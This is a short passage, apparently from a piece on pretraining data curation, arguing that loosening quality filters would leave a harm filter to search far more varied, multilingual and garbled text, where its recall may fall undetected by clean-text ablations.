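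Looser quality filters would make a harm filter's task harder. The web text that O'Brien and colleagues used had already passed a strict quality classifier. A developer who followed the advice to train on everything would have to find harmful documents in about 40 times as much text, including garbled pages and many languages that the filter's training examples did not cover. A harm filter validated on clean English text may have much lower recall on this text, and an ablation that tests the filter only on clean text would not detect such a drop.
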